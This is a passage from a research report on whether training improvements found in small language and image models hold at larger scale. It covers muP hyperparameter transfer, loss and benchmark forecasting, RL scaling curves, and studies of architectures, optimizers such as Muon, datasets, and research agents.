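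Maximal update parametrization (muP) is a set of rules that corrects for this. For Adam, it divides the learning rate of the inner layers by the width and adjusts the starting weights and the output layer to match. A training step then changes each layer's output by about the same amount at any width. If the best rate for the inner layers is 0.01 at a width of 256, muP gives about 0.0003 at a width of 8,192. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced tuning a small model under these rules and carrying the settings over to a large one without further tuning. In one of its experiments, described in *Towards Guided Descent* (2025), researchers tuned a model of 40 million parameters and used the settings for one of 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model.

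The original rules deal with width and do not guarantee good settings for a different batch size or a longer run. They can also fail when depth changes. In a test described in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), researchers tuned a small 12-layer image-recognition network and used muP to transfer the learning rate. The transferred rate worked for three networks of similar depth, but a much deeper one learned even its training images poorly. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the rules to all the dimensions in its title.

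Marin, a community that trains language models in the open, uses extended rules like these. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the public page for one model in its Delphi ladder, the learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.3. If nothing else changes, a run on 600 billion tokens therefore gets about a fifth of the learning rate of a run on 2.5 billion. Reflection instead fits formulas for the best learning rate and weight decay to extensive tests on the smaller runs in its ladder, and uses almost the same exponent for the number of tokens, 0.32.

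These rules matter for verification because a new optimizer may need different ones. If its learning rate is right for small models but wrong for large ones, its multiplier will fall as the models grow, and researchers may wrongly conclude that the idea works only at small scale. The optimizer comparison includes a check that the transferred settings were close to the best ones, but warns that the learning-rate rule may not hold for larger models.

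### How accurate are the forecasts?

The best-known early forecast was OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss, described in *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same methods, with up to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted the formula above, including an irreducible loss, to their results. It used the fit to predict GPT-4's loss on company code that was not in the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any of that run's results, and reported that it was highly accurate.

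More recent projects have published their forecast errors. Marin preregistered a forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOP, using 300 times less compute than the run, and came within 0.2% of the final loss. Reflection reports that Beam matched its predicted loss at the end of a ladder spanning four orders of magnitude in compute. *Universal scaling law* gives a forecast for MAI-Base-2 that came within 0.3% of the final loss after an extrapolation of about 130-fold.

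The forecast for MAI-Base-2 also used three measurements from the first 23% of the large run. *Meta Models* (2026) forecast the course of a Marin model with 535 billion parameters from four smaller runs and five measurements in the first 4% of the model's training. The paper attributes the method's accuracy to those five measurements, since the smaller runs alone left an average error of 0.079. A company could use such a forecast to stop a bad run early, but only after it had chosen its recipe.

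An error of 0.2%, though impressive for a forecast of one model's loss, is large for a comparison between two methods. In the crossing example, the old method's loss at Grok 4's size is 2.262, so a 0.2% error is 0.0045, and the two methods differ by only 0.005 there. At that point on the curve, the error corresponds to about 20% of the compute. Some of the error cancels in a comparison because both methods share the same text and probably a similar E. An error in the difference between their exponents does not cancel, and it matters more the further the curves extend, as *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains.

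### Predicting benchmark scores

A benchmark score can be much harder to predict than the loss. Suppose a model must get ten steps right in a row to solve a problem. If it gets each step right half the time, it solves about one problem in a thousand. At 90% per step, it solves about 35% of them. Accuracy per step may improve smoothly as models grow, but the small models would all score close to zero, with no trend to extend.

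In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined an earlier project's results on 46 tasks. Only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell, or were too noisy to show a clear trend. Details of the experiment could also change the results. On one question-answering task, which of two training datasets looked better depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web pages or on program code. A commonsense test gave an erratic trend in one project and a clean one in another. The 39% comes from a single project's tasks and methods, and the researchers acknowledge that better techniques might overcome these difficulties.

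Later work has made progress on predicting benchmark scores. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2026) found that a simple formula could predict benchmark accuracy directly from compute. It tested models with up to 17 billion parameters and extrapolated to training budgets up to 6.7 times larger, a short extrapolation compared with those made for loss. Marin predicts scores in two stages. It first forecasts the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which improves smoothly even while the score is near chance. It then converts that probability into a score using a curve fitted to other developers' models.

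Another approach is to make the test easier for small models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gave models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence their choice of words. The paper varied the amount of help and fitted one formula that predicts accuracy from compute and help. Setting the help to zero gives a forecast for the original test. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the paper used Delphi models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP to predict the score of the 10²³ FLOP model. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. An ordinary curve was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when fitted to models of up to 10²² FLOP. Across several model families and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

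A forecast error of 4.3 points is still too large to decide between two recipes that differ by one point. But hints can still help compare models, because they widen the gaps between models while mostly preserving their order. With one hinted answer per problem, van Adrichem and colleagues could rank very similar models as accurately as with five ordinary answers.

For some ideas, researchers may not need to forecast scores. Lourie and colleagues (2026) argue that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when their losses are equal, even if their architectures and settings differ. If so, a better optimizer or architecture gives the same abilities with less compute. They tested this only on small models and easy tests. MiniMax's more efficient form of attention did well in small models but poorly at multi-step reasoning in large ones, which is a reason for caution about architectures.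 The argument does not apply to changes in the training text, because a lower loss may only mean that the new text is easier to predict.

### Predicting reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is harder to predict than pre-training because the training data change as the model improves. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that the model learns from its own attempts, whereas pre-training uses a fixed collection of text.

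Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for a usable law. Most of their experiments trained a model with eight billion parameters on mathematics problems that a program could check. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate, the share of answers that were correct, on 1,000 problems held back from training. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

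R(C) = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and R_max is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when progress did not yet follow the curve.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" tested changes to the training method in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours and combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL. It then ran ScaleRL several times for 16,000 GPU-hours each, leaving out a different component each time, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted to the first 8,000 hours predicted the rest well. In the largest test, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run correctly predicted its course up to 100,000 and put the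 ceiling on the share of problems solved at 0.645. A power law like the one used for pre-training, fitted to the same data, put the ceiling at 1.0, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out a little more of the early data changed the power law's estimate to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

Gains can disappear here too, because some methods improve quickly and then level off. Suppose two methods start at a pass rate of 30% with B = 1.7. The first has a ceiling of 55% and makes half its gain by 2,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 62% but takes 5,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. At 2,000 GPU-hours the first method scores 42.5% and the second 35.6%, but by 20,000 the second is ahead, with 59.2% to the first's 54.5%. Khatri and colleagues found that small batches looked better early in training but larger ones ended higher.

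The value of a change also depended on the rest of the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 0.52 to 0.61, but made little difference to the eight-billion-parameter model once the other improvements were in place. Ceilings varied by up to 0.015 across three runs of the same recipe, so the researchers treated differences below 0.02 as noise.

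These forecasts save much less compute than those for pre-training. Marin predicted a run's loss using 300 times less compute than the run itself, while the longest ScaleRL forecast needed half of the run. The ScaleRL forecast also predicted how the same model would continue, not how a larger one would behave. Pre-training loss may help predict how larger models will respond to reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), models with a lower pre-training loss did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99.

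The ceiling is the most useful number for choosing a method and the hardest to estimate early. The same study found that researchers can't estimate it reliably until a run is long enough to level off, and it fitted a straight line to shorter runs. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), an S-shaped curve and a line that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute both fitted the measurements well but gave very different forecasts for longer runs. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) treats fitted curves as an extra way to compare methods, not as a substitute for long runs.

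## How often does a gain found at small scale hold at larger scale?

Researchers have tested how well gains from changes to architectures, optimizers and training data carry over from small models to larger ones. They mostly compared other people's published methods again under equal conditions.

### Architectures

Researchers proposed many changes to the transformer after its invention in 2017, but developers adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tried to find out why. They rebuilt dozens of the changes in one codebase at Google and trained each version of a 223-million-parameter model with the same settings. Most changes brought no meaningful improvement on tests of language understanding, summarisation, question answering and translation. Those that helped tended to be minor, to make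 the model larger or slower, or to come from the codebase the team used. Coding errors are unlikely to explain these results, because the team asked the inventors of 12 methods to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed that it was correct.

This study used only one model size, so it can't show what happens to a gain as models grow. It does show that a gain can depend on the code and settings its inventors used. When another team fails to reproduce such a gain in a larger model, the cause may be a difference in code or settings rather than the model's size.

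In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 models of different sizes across ten architectures, most with between 15 million and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for three of the architectures. The Evolved Transformer came from an automated search, and the Performer uses an approximation of attention that takes less compute.

| Size (parameters) | Plain transformer | Evolved Transformer | Performer |
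|---|---|---|---|
| 16–19 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.88 |
| 60–79 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 2.44 |
| 218–224 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 2.23 |
| 0.7–1.0 billion | 1.61 | 1.62 | 2.16 |
| 2.2–2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | not trained |

The Evolved Transformer was slightly ahead of the plain transformer at the smallest size and behind it at every other size. The Performer was behind throughout, and the gap widened. Between the third and fourth rows, its loss fell by 0.07, while the plain transformer's fell by 0.14. The plain transformer improved fastest with scale, although it was not the best at every size. Some gains lasted. A version that mixes several sets of output probabilities had a lower loss than the plain transformer at all five sizes, though the largest model of this type needed about 75% more compute per prediction. All the architectures shared one training recipe, so poorly suited settings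 may explain part of the differences. The study also included a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, but the team warns that it scaled this model badly.

In 2026, Zhao, Lu and colleagues at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer ideas in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. They tested 19 changes by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on 23 billion tokens each and comparing their average scores on 12 benchmarks. Repeated runs of the unmodified model had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and six changes beat the unmodified model by more than twice that. With 19 changes tested, some of these gains could be luck, so the team also applied a stricter threshold, which only two changes passed. Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero, gained 0.9 points, and HybridNorm, which moves some of the rescaling layers, gained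 0.7.

The team then trained 12 of the changes in models of 3 billion parameters. Three of them made training break down, including HybridNorm, which failed at nearly the same point with three different seeds. Of the other nine, seven still scored above the unmodified model, as they had at the smaller size, and two still scored far below it. But the order among the seven changed a great deal. Softpick fell from first to sixth, and a combination of two other changes rose from sixth to first.

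All seven gains are measured against a single run of the unmodified 3-billion-parameter model, so an unusually poor result in that run would inflate them all. Chance probably doesn't explain the gains, because they range from 0.9 to 1.7 points, several times the noise at the smaller size. The larger runs used only 2.5 times as much compute as the smaller ones, which is a bigger limitation. Zhao and colleagues also used the same settings for every method, so HybridNorm might have held up with a lower learning rate.

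They argue that loss is a poor guide for changes to attention, citing one change that raised the loss by only 2.4% but lowered the benchmark average by 16 points. On the hypothetical baseline curve from the previous section, however, a 2.4% rise in loss is equivalent to losing nearly three-quarters of the compute, so a test based on loss would have rejected this change too.

### Optimizers

Inventors of new optimizers often claim to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested ten such optimizers on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They measured the speedup by comparing how much text a model needs to reach a given loss, which for a fixed model size is the same as the compute multiplier.

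Many of the earlier claims relied on a badly tuned baseline. Several papers had used the same settings for AdamW, and changing only the learning rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast, which was enough to account for a claimed twofold gain. Using the same settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair, because Lion works best with a weight decay (how strongly training shrinks the weights) of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

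Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until no change helped. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer was more than 1.4 times as fast. The best ones, including Muon, were 1.3 or 1.4 times as fast in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as fast in the largest. At that size, the speedup had no visible effect on benchmarks, where the AdamW model averaged 67.2% and the Muon model 67.0%. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but the team did not train a model of that size.

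They also warn against comparing optimizers partway through training. The loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate comes down, so the optimizer with the lower loss halfway through may finish with the higher one. Agents in the speedrun risked this mistake when they stopped runs early.

*Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* attributes the fading advantage to settings that no longer suit the larger models. The researchers tuned Muon and two related optimizers, SOAP and Shampoo, on a model with 190 million parameters, then scaled the learning rate by the muP rules and made the weight decay inversely proportional to the model's width. All three stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW up to 1.4 billion parameters. When the researchers left the settings unchanged, the advantage quickly disappeared as the models grew.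 When they scaled Muon's settings by a rule that suits AdamW, its speedup at the largest size fell below 1.1 times.

This does not fully settle the disagreement, because Wen and colleagues also adjusted their settings for size. They fitted a formula to the best settings for smaller models and used it to choose settings for the largest. When they ran a full search with AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, the formula's settings came within 0.003 of the best loss, but they describe no such search for Muon. The two studies also used different batch sizes, and Wen and colleagues' lowest speed-up came from models trained on eight times as much text per parameter as those in the other study. A third team, at Moonshot AI, reported a speed-up of about 2 for models with 400 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Estimates of Muon's speed-up near 1.4 billion parameters therefore range from 1.1 to 2, even without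 extrapolating to larger models.

### Training data

The best evidence on training data comes from *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Allen Institute for AI. *DataDecide* trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, using 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds for each dataset. It ranked the datasets by average score on ten benchmarks and checked how often a small model put a pair of datasets in the same order as the largest model.

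Models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two datasets would produce the better large model for about 80% of the 300 possible pairs of 25 datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. This is fairly accurate for a test that used around a fiftieth of the compute of the largest models, but the difference in scale was small. Some of the errors may come from noise in the large models, since two runs on the same data could differ by as much as two percentage points on most benchmarks.

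The team tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several small sizes and extrapolating, but none led to better decisions than spending the same compute on one size and picking the winner. In principle, curves should do better, because they can predict that one dataset will overtake another at larger scale, while a ranking at one size cannot. The researchers saw many such crossings but found them hard to tell apart from noise.

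Scoring the small models by the probability they assigned to the right answer, as Marin does in its forecasts, helped more. With this measure, tiny models using 0.01% of the largest model's compute could order more than 80% of pairs correctly on several benchmarks, including two programming tests. On two mathematics tests, decisions stayed close to chance. One set of easy science questions gave useful rankings with about 100,000 times less compute than the target, while BoolQ, a reading test, became informative only partway through the training of full-size models.

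All this took about 820,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $2 million at $2.50 an hour. This cost is one reason public studies stop at a billion parameters. To find out how often a small test picks the right dataset, researchers must also train large models on the datasets that lose.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some gains grow at larger scale instead of fading. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small modern transformer and removed its improvements one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Most increased efficiency by less than a factor of 2. Together, all the changes they tested since 2012 increased it by a factor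 of 7.9, though multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7. Gains measured one at a time can therefore overstate their combined effect, even at the same scale.

Most of the missing progress appeared when the team varied the amount of compute. Before transformers, the leading language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process text one token at a time and carry forward a running summary. A transformer can instead access any earlier token directly. The team trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, and tuned the learning rate for both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. These results imply that the gap nearly doubles whenever the LSTM's compute grows tenfold, given the exponent of 0.093 that the team found for the transformer.

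Extending the curves gives a roughly 77-fold gap at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues compared LSTMs with transformers trained according to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* and got a 352-fold gap. That paper's advice is itself an example of small experiments misleading researchers. Published in 2020, it recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model and relatively little on more text. In 2022, DeepMind's work on Chinchilla found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. Later researchers traced the difference partly to the small models behind the earlier advice. The two approaches are almost equally efficient within the range the 2020 paper tested, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's is 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute levels.

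The team estimates that all the changes together made training 3,360 times more efficient, and that the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain over the same period might be just 20 times. The remaining changes, such as newer activation functions and normalisation, seemed to help about equally at every size. When the team undid four of them at once, the transformer's loss still fell with compute at almost the same rate.

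The larger figures are uncertain. Training a model with 29 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the 2023 estimate extrapolates to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, about 130,000 times as much, so it is very sensitive to the exponents. Researchers have also spent years learning how to tune transformers at different sizes but little effort on LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. The two largest contributions still made up most of the total when the team changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as conclusively shown that progress in algorithms has mostly favoured large scales. That is too strong if the conclusion depends on such small models, although the growth in the gap between 7.9 million and 29 million parameters was measured directly.

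By contrast, Gundlach reports in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that the speedrun's improvements seem to help models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters by similar amounts, with slightly larger gains in the smaller model. None of the changes clearly became more valuable with scale. Keller Jordan, the contest's founder, has said that some of them are unlikely to work in larger models, and Gundlach suspects that others are tricks for one model size, such as a finely adjusted learning rate.

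These results are compatible. The 2025 study picked changes that had become historically important, so it would naturally include those that produce gains at scale. The speedrun rewards any change that works in one small model, and its rules leave less room for a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers.

### Mistakes in both directions

A small test can mislead in two ways. It can show a gain that fades at larger scale, as the Evolved Transformer's small lead did and as the crossing curves in the previous section illustrate. It can also lead researchers to reject an idea that would help only in a large model. For example, a new architecture might have a compute multiplier of 0.9 at 10²⁰ FLOP, meaning it is 10% less efficient than the old one, but an exponent 4% larger. Its multiplier would rise by about 10% with every tenfold increase in compute. It would match the old architecture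 at 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, and its multiplier would reach nearly 1.7 in a run the size of Grok 4's. A company that followed Hugging Face's rule of thumb, which rules out whatever hurts a small model, would never discover this advantage.

If a company pursues an idea whose gain fades with scale, it can discover the mistake as it tests the idea at larger scales. If it rejects an idea that would have helped at larger scale, the mistake usually goes unnoticed, because nobody pays to scale up an idea that has already lost. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that such ideas exist, but they have no example. Even the transformer was well ahead of the LSTM in the smallest comparison, so a small test would have underestimated its value but would not have led a company to reject it.

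Attention Residuals, a Moonshot AI method that lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers, may help only at larger scale. Moonshot reports benefits in a large mixture-of-experts model, but when Zhao and colleagues tried the method, it lowered the benchmark average by 6.1 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 6.7 at 3 billion. If scale explained the different results, the drop should have shrunk between those two sizes. It didn't, so a difference in the code or settings seems at least as likely.

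Studies of published methods also can't show how often a typical new idea holds up. Researchers tend to publish the ideas that worked in their own tests, and some of those worked by luck, so part of any later shortfall is the winner's curse. A company that measures its own ideas carefully might lose fewer gains as it scales up, or it might lose more if its agents search one small model so thoroughly that they mostly find tricks that work only at that size.

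### How Muon reached the largest models

Muon is the clearest case of a small-scale invention that reached very large models. It started in 2024 in the speedrun, on a model with 124 million parameters. Less than a year later, Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, which has about 8,000 times as many parameters.

The gradient for a matrix of weights usually pushes strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. Muon averages recent gradients and then makes these strengths roughly equal, using five rounds of matrix multiplication. It trains only the weight matrices in the inner layers, while Adam trains the other parameters, such as those that turn tokens into numbers at the start of the model.

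The original version had two problems in larger runs. One, according to *AdaMuon* (2025), was that the weights could grow too large for bf16, the 16-bit number format common in training, to store precisely. The gaps between neighbouring numbers in bf16 widen as the numbers grow, so rounding can erase a small update to a large weight. Moonshot AI's researchers fixed this by adding weight decay.

The other problem was that Muon and Adam needed separate learning rates. Once Muon has equalised the strengths, the typical size of an entry in an update depends on the shape of the matrix. For a matrix with *m* rows and *n* columns:

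typical entry = 1 ÷ √(larger of *m* and *n*)

The typical entry of an update is 0.031 for a square matrix 1,024 wide, but only 0.011 for one 8,192 wide, so the updates to each weight shrink as the model gets wider. Moonshot AI's researchers multiplied each update by 0.2 × √(larger of *m* and *n*), which makes the typical entry 0.2 in a matrix of any shape, close to the usual size with AdamW. One learning rate could then work for both optimizers. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI used the factor 0.2 in Kimi K2 and in an earlier model, Moonlight, and that DeepSeek used 0.18 in DeepSeek-V4.

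Neither fix changes Muon's basic idea, but without them, a company that tried Muon in a large model might have seen it fail and concluded that the idea did not scale. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* argues that one of the fixes, matching AdamW's update size, is the wrong way to adjust Muon's learning rate for width. If so, Muon succeeded at a trillion parameters with imperfect settings and could have done better. Kimi K2 also needed a further variant, MuonClip, and other developers had to solve the problems described at the start of this report with memory and with dividing the work among chips.

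Kimi K2 shows that Muon can train a model of that size, but Moonshot AI has not published a matching run with AdamW, so we can't tell how much compute Muon saves there. The forecast by Wen and colleagues that Muon would fall behind at 7 billion parameters doesn't settle the question either, because it assumed about 20 training tokens per parameter, and Kimi K2 had about 480 per active parameter. In the smaller models, Muon's lead over AdamW tended to grow with the amount of text, although other optimizers overtook Muon. DeepSeek has also adopted Muon, which suggests that it too expected a benefit at large scale.

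### How far the evidence reaches

| Study | Range of scale (parameters) | What it compared | How well small runs predicted large ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narang and colleagues | 223 million only | Dozens of transformer changes | Not tested; most published gains did not appear in a shared codebase |
| Tay and colleagues | About 15 million to 3 billion, plus larger mixture-of-experts models | Ten architectures | The best architecture changed with size |
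| Zhao and colleagues | 1.2 to 3 billion | 12 transformer changes at both sizes | Nine kept their direction but not their order; three failed to train |
| Wen and colleagues | 130 million to 1.2 billion | Ten optimizers against AdamW | The best speed-ups fell from 1.3–1.4 to about 1.1 |
| *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* | 190 million to 1.4 billion | Three optimizers against AdamW | Speed-ups stayed near 1.4 with well-scaled settings |
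| Magnusson and colleagues | 4 million to 1 billion | 25 datasets | Models of 150 million ordered about 80% of pairs correctly |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.6 to 29 million | Transformers against LSTMs | The gain grew from 7.9 to 29 |
| Gundlach | 124 million to 1.5 billion | Speedrun improvements | Gains were similar, and slightly smaller in the larger model |

The largest runs by Wen and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 193 billion tokens, which takes about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. Grok 4 used roughly 360,000 times as much. The pair of mixture-of-experts models from the previous section, whose loss curves converged, reached about 10²² FLOP, still 50,000 times less than Grok 4. In the studies that measured the same gain at several sizes, the larger models usually had no more than about ten times as many parameters as the smaller ones. A company that relies on these results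 for a frontier run has to assume that the same pattern continues over a much larger increase in scale.

AI companies must have far better evidence, since they test ideas on progressively larger models before every large run, but they do not publish their records of which gains lasted. Their technical reports mostly describe the methods they kept, so outsiders can count successes like Muon but not the ideas that looked equally good in small models and failed in larger ones.

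## Have gains found by agents held at larger scale?

Research agents have found many improvements in small models, but people have seldom trained a larger model to check whether an improvement holds. The agents' speedrun records, for example, were all set at a single model size. The best-documented tests at larger scale come from half a dozen projects in 2025 and 2026. Several gains held in models of up to about a billion parameters, but one idea that Anthropic tried in its production training showed no clear benefit.

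### Gains that lasted in larger models

Andrej Karpathy, who created autoresearch, also maintains nanochat, an open project for training small chatbots cheaply. In March 2026 he used a private version of autoresearch to improve nanochat. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent tried about 700 changes in two days on a 12-layer model and kept about 20 that lowered the loss. Karpathy then applied the changes it kept to a 24-layer model.

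The project ranks recipes by how long eight H100 chips need to train a model that beats GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on CORE, a combination of 22 tests. nanochat's *Leaderboard* reports that the agent's changes cut this time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The 24-layer model has about 730 million parameters by the count that the project uses to set the length of training. The model page *d12_optimized_286m_seed1* gives 110 million for a 12-layer model, apparently by the same count. If the amount of training text grew in proportion, the larger run took about 44 times as much compute. That is a substantial increase, but the run's 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP is only a quarter of the compute used in the $210 test described earlier.

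Luck is unlikely to explain the result. Seven runs of the previous recipe averaged 0.257 on CORE, ranging from 0.251 to 0.268, and three missed the target of 0.2565. Karpathy's five runs of the new recipe used 8% less text and averaged 0.269. If both recipes are equally noisy, the difference is nearly four standard errors. But the leaderboard has no matching figure for the 12-layer model, so it can't show whether the gain shrank. It also reports only the combined effect of the changes, and some of them may have stopped helping.

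At least one setting tuned on the 12-layer model had already failed to carry over to a larger one. A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a batch size of half a million tokens was too small for a 26-layer model. A million worked better, so he replaced the fixed number with a formula based on depth. An agent that searches at only one model size can't discover that a setting should change with depth.

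Critics cited by Fortune (2026) said autoresearch had done little more than rediscover part of AutoML, an older family of methods that search automatically for good settings and architectures. Karpathy replied that some of those methods were much weaker. In a second round, he told the agent to look for ideas in the speedrun. The agent added new components to the architecture as well as tuning settings, and the time fell to 1.65 hours.

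Two other projects searched for better forms of linear attention. With standard attention, the compute per token grows with the length of the text. Linear attention instead updates a fixed-size memory after each token, which takes less compute for long texts but can lose information.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, an agent system that ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. Of the designs it tested, 1,350 did better than DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention. The team retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters, and 105 still did better. This 70% is the closest thing to a published success rate for agents' ideas. However, the test was limited because each of the larger models trained on only a billion tokens, about three per parameter.

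The team then trained the best five designs with 1.3 billion parameters, using nearly 1,000 times as much compute as a search run. The designs beat DeltaNet's average score of 51.04 by 0.07 to 0.97 points. Mamba2, which human researchers designed, beat it by 0.34. The five designs gained an average of 0.77 points on the tests that had guided the search, but only 0.29 on six new tests. Xu and colleagues present the gain on the new tests as evidence against overfitting. However, it is less than half the gain on the original tests, which is what we would expect if the search had partly adapted to them. Zhao and colleagues measured noise of 0.2 points in models of similar size on other benchmarks. If that applies here, the largest gain is probably real, but the smallest could easily be chance.

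The comparison also favours the new designs because every model trained on the same amount of text rather than for the same time. In training, the five designs process 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet and need 42% to 99% more memory. In the time they take to train on 15 billion tokens, DeltaNet could train on 18 to 22 billion, which might erase their advantage of less than one point.

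The first version of the paper compared its results to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best Go players. In the online thread *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Jimmc414 wrote that it could be a very big paper if the claims were reproducible. Another commenter argued that if the breakthrough were that large, someone else would have made the comparison. The team has since repeated a shortened search twice with similar progress, which supports the search method but not the gains at 1.3 billion parameters. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, so it adds no independent evidence.

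*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent search that made a fairer comparison. It gave every architecture the same training compute, so designs that needed more compute per token saw less text. It also rejected any design whose training steps took 1.2 times as long as the baseline's. Sixteen GPT-6 Astra agents, each briefed in a different science, did 80 rounds of research on models with 150 million parameters. Their best design adds a second, simpler memory to GDN2, an existing form of linear attention. When the researchers trained it with 1.3 billion parameters and about 58 times the compute, it beat GDN2 at predicting text, common-sense reasoning and retrieving information from long passages. The optimizer settings followed those of GDN2's developers, which if anything should have helped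 the baseline.

This is the strongest public evidence that an agent's idea can work in a larger model, but it covers only one design. The agents also chose that design using several kinds of test. When the team rewarded them only for lower loss, their improvements carried over less consistently to the other tests.

### Gains that faded, reversed or disappeared

An agent can also tune a recipe too closely to the length of its test runs. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) had agents improve small training programs in ten-minute runs, then trained six of the winning programs for an hour. At half an hour, one of them needed 43% less text than the original program to reach the same quality, and it stayed ahead until about minute 51. By the end of the hour, all six had fallen behind the original.

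The likely cause is the learning rate schedule. In the program that led until minute 51, the learning rate had dropped to 2% of its peak by minute 27, so the model learned little after that. A researcher would normally stretch this schedule to fit a longer run, which makes the test harsh. In a gentler test, Chen and colleagues gave an agent a library of the ideas from all the searches and let it combine and adapt them in one-hour runs. The resulting program reached a loss of 2.544, against 2.617 for the original with the same compute. The ideas therefore seem to have held up better in longer runs than the programs that contained them, although some of this gain may come from the extra round of searching.

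Settings can even reverse their effect. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, describe an agent that ran about 100 experiments over ten weeks to design an image-recognition model. It began with a model of 5.8 million parameters that sorted pictures into ten classes, then moved to one of 22 million parameters and 100 classes. Three of its earlier choices turned out to be wrong for the new model:

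| Training choice | Effect on accuracy at 5.8 million parameters | Effect at 22 million |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | −0.68 points | +0.77 points |
| Label smoothing (treating the correct label as slightly uncertain) | −0.13 points | +0.30 points |
| Removing drop-path (no longer skipping random parts of the network in training) | +0.46 points | −0.60 points |

The agent carried the old choices over without comment and rechecked them only after a person told it to retune the recipe. It then used several experiments to undo them. Safdar and Saadeldin suggest that agents record the model size and dataset behind each finding and repeat the most important tests when either changes. The best agents in the speedrun already did something similar when their recipe changed.

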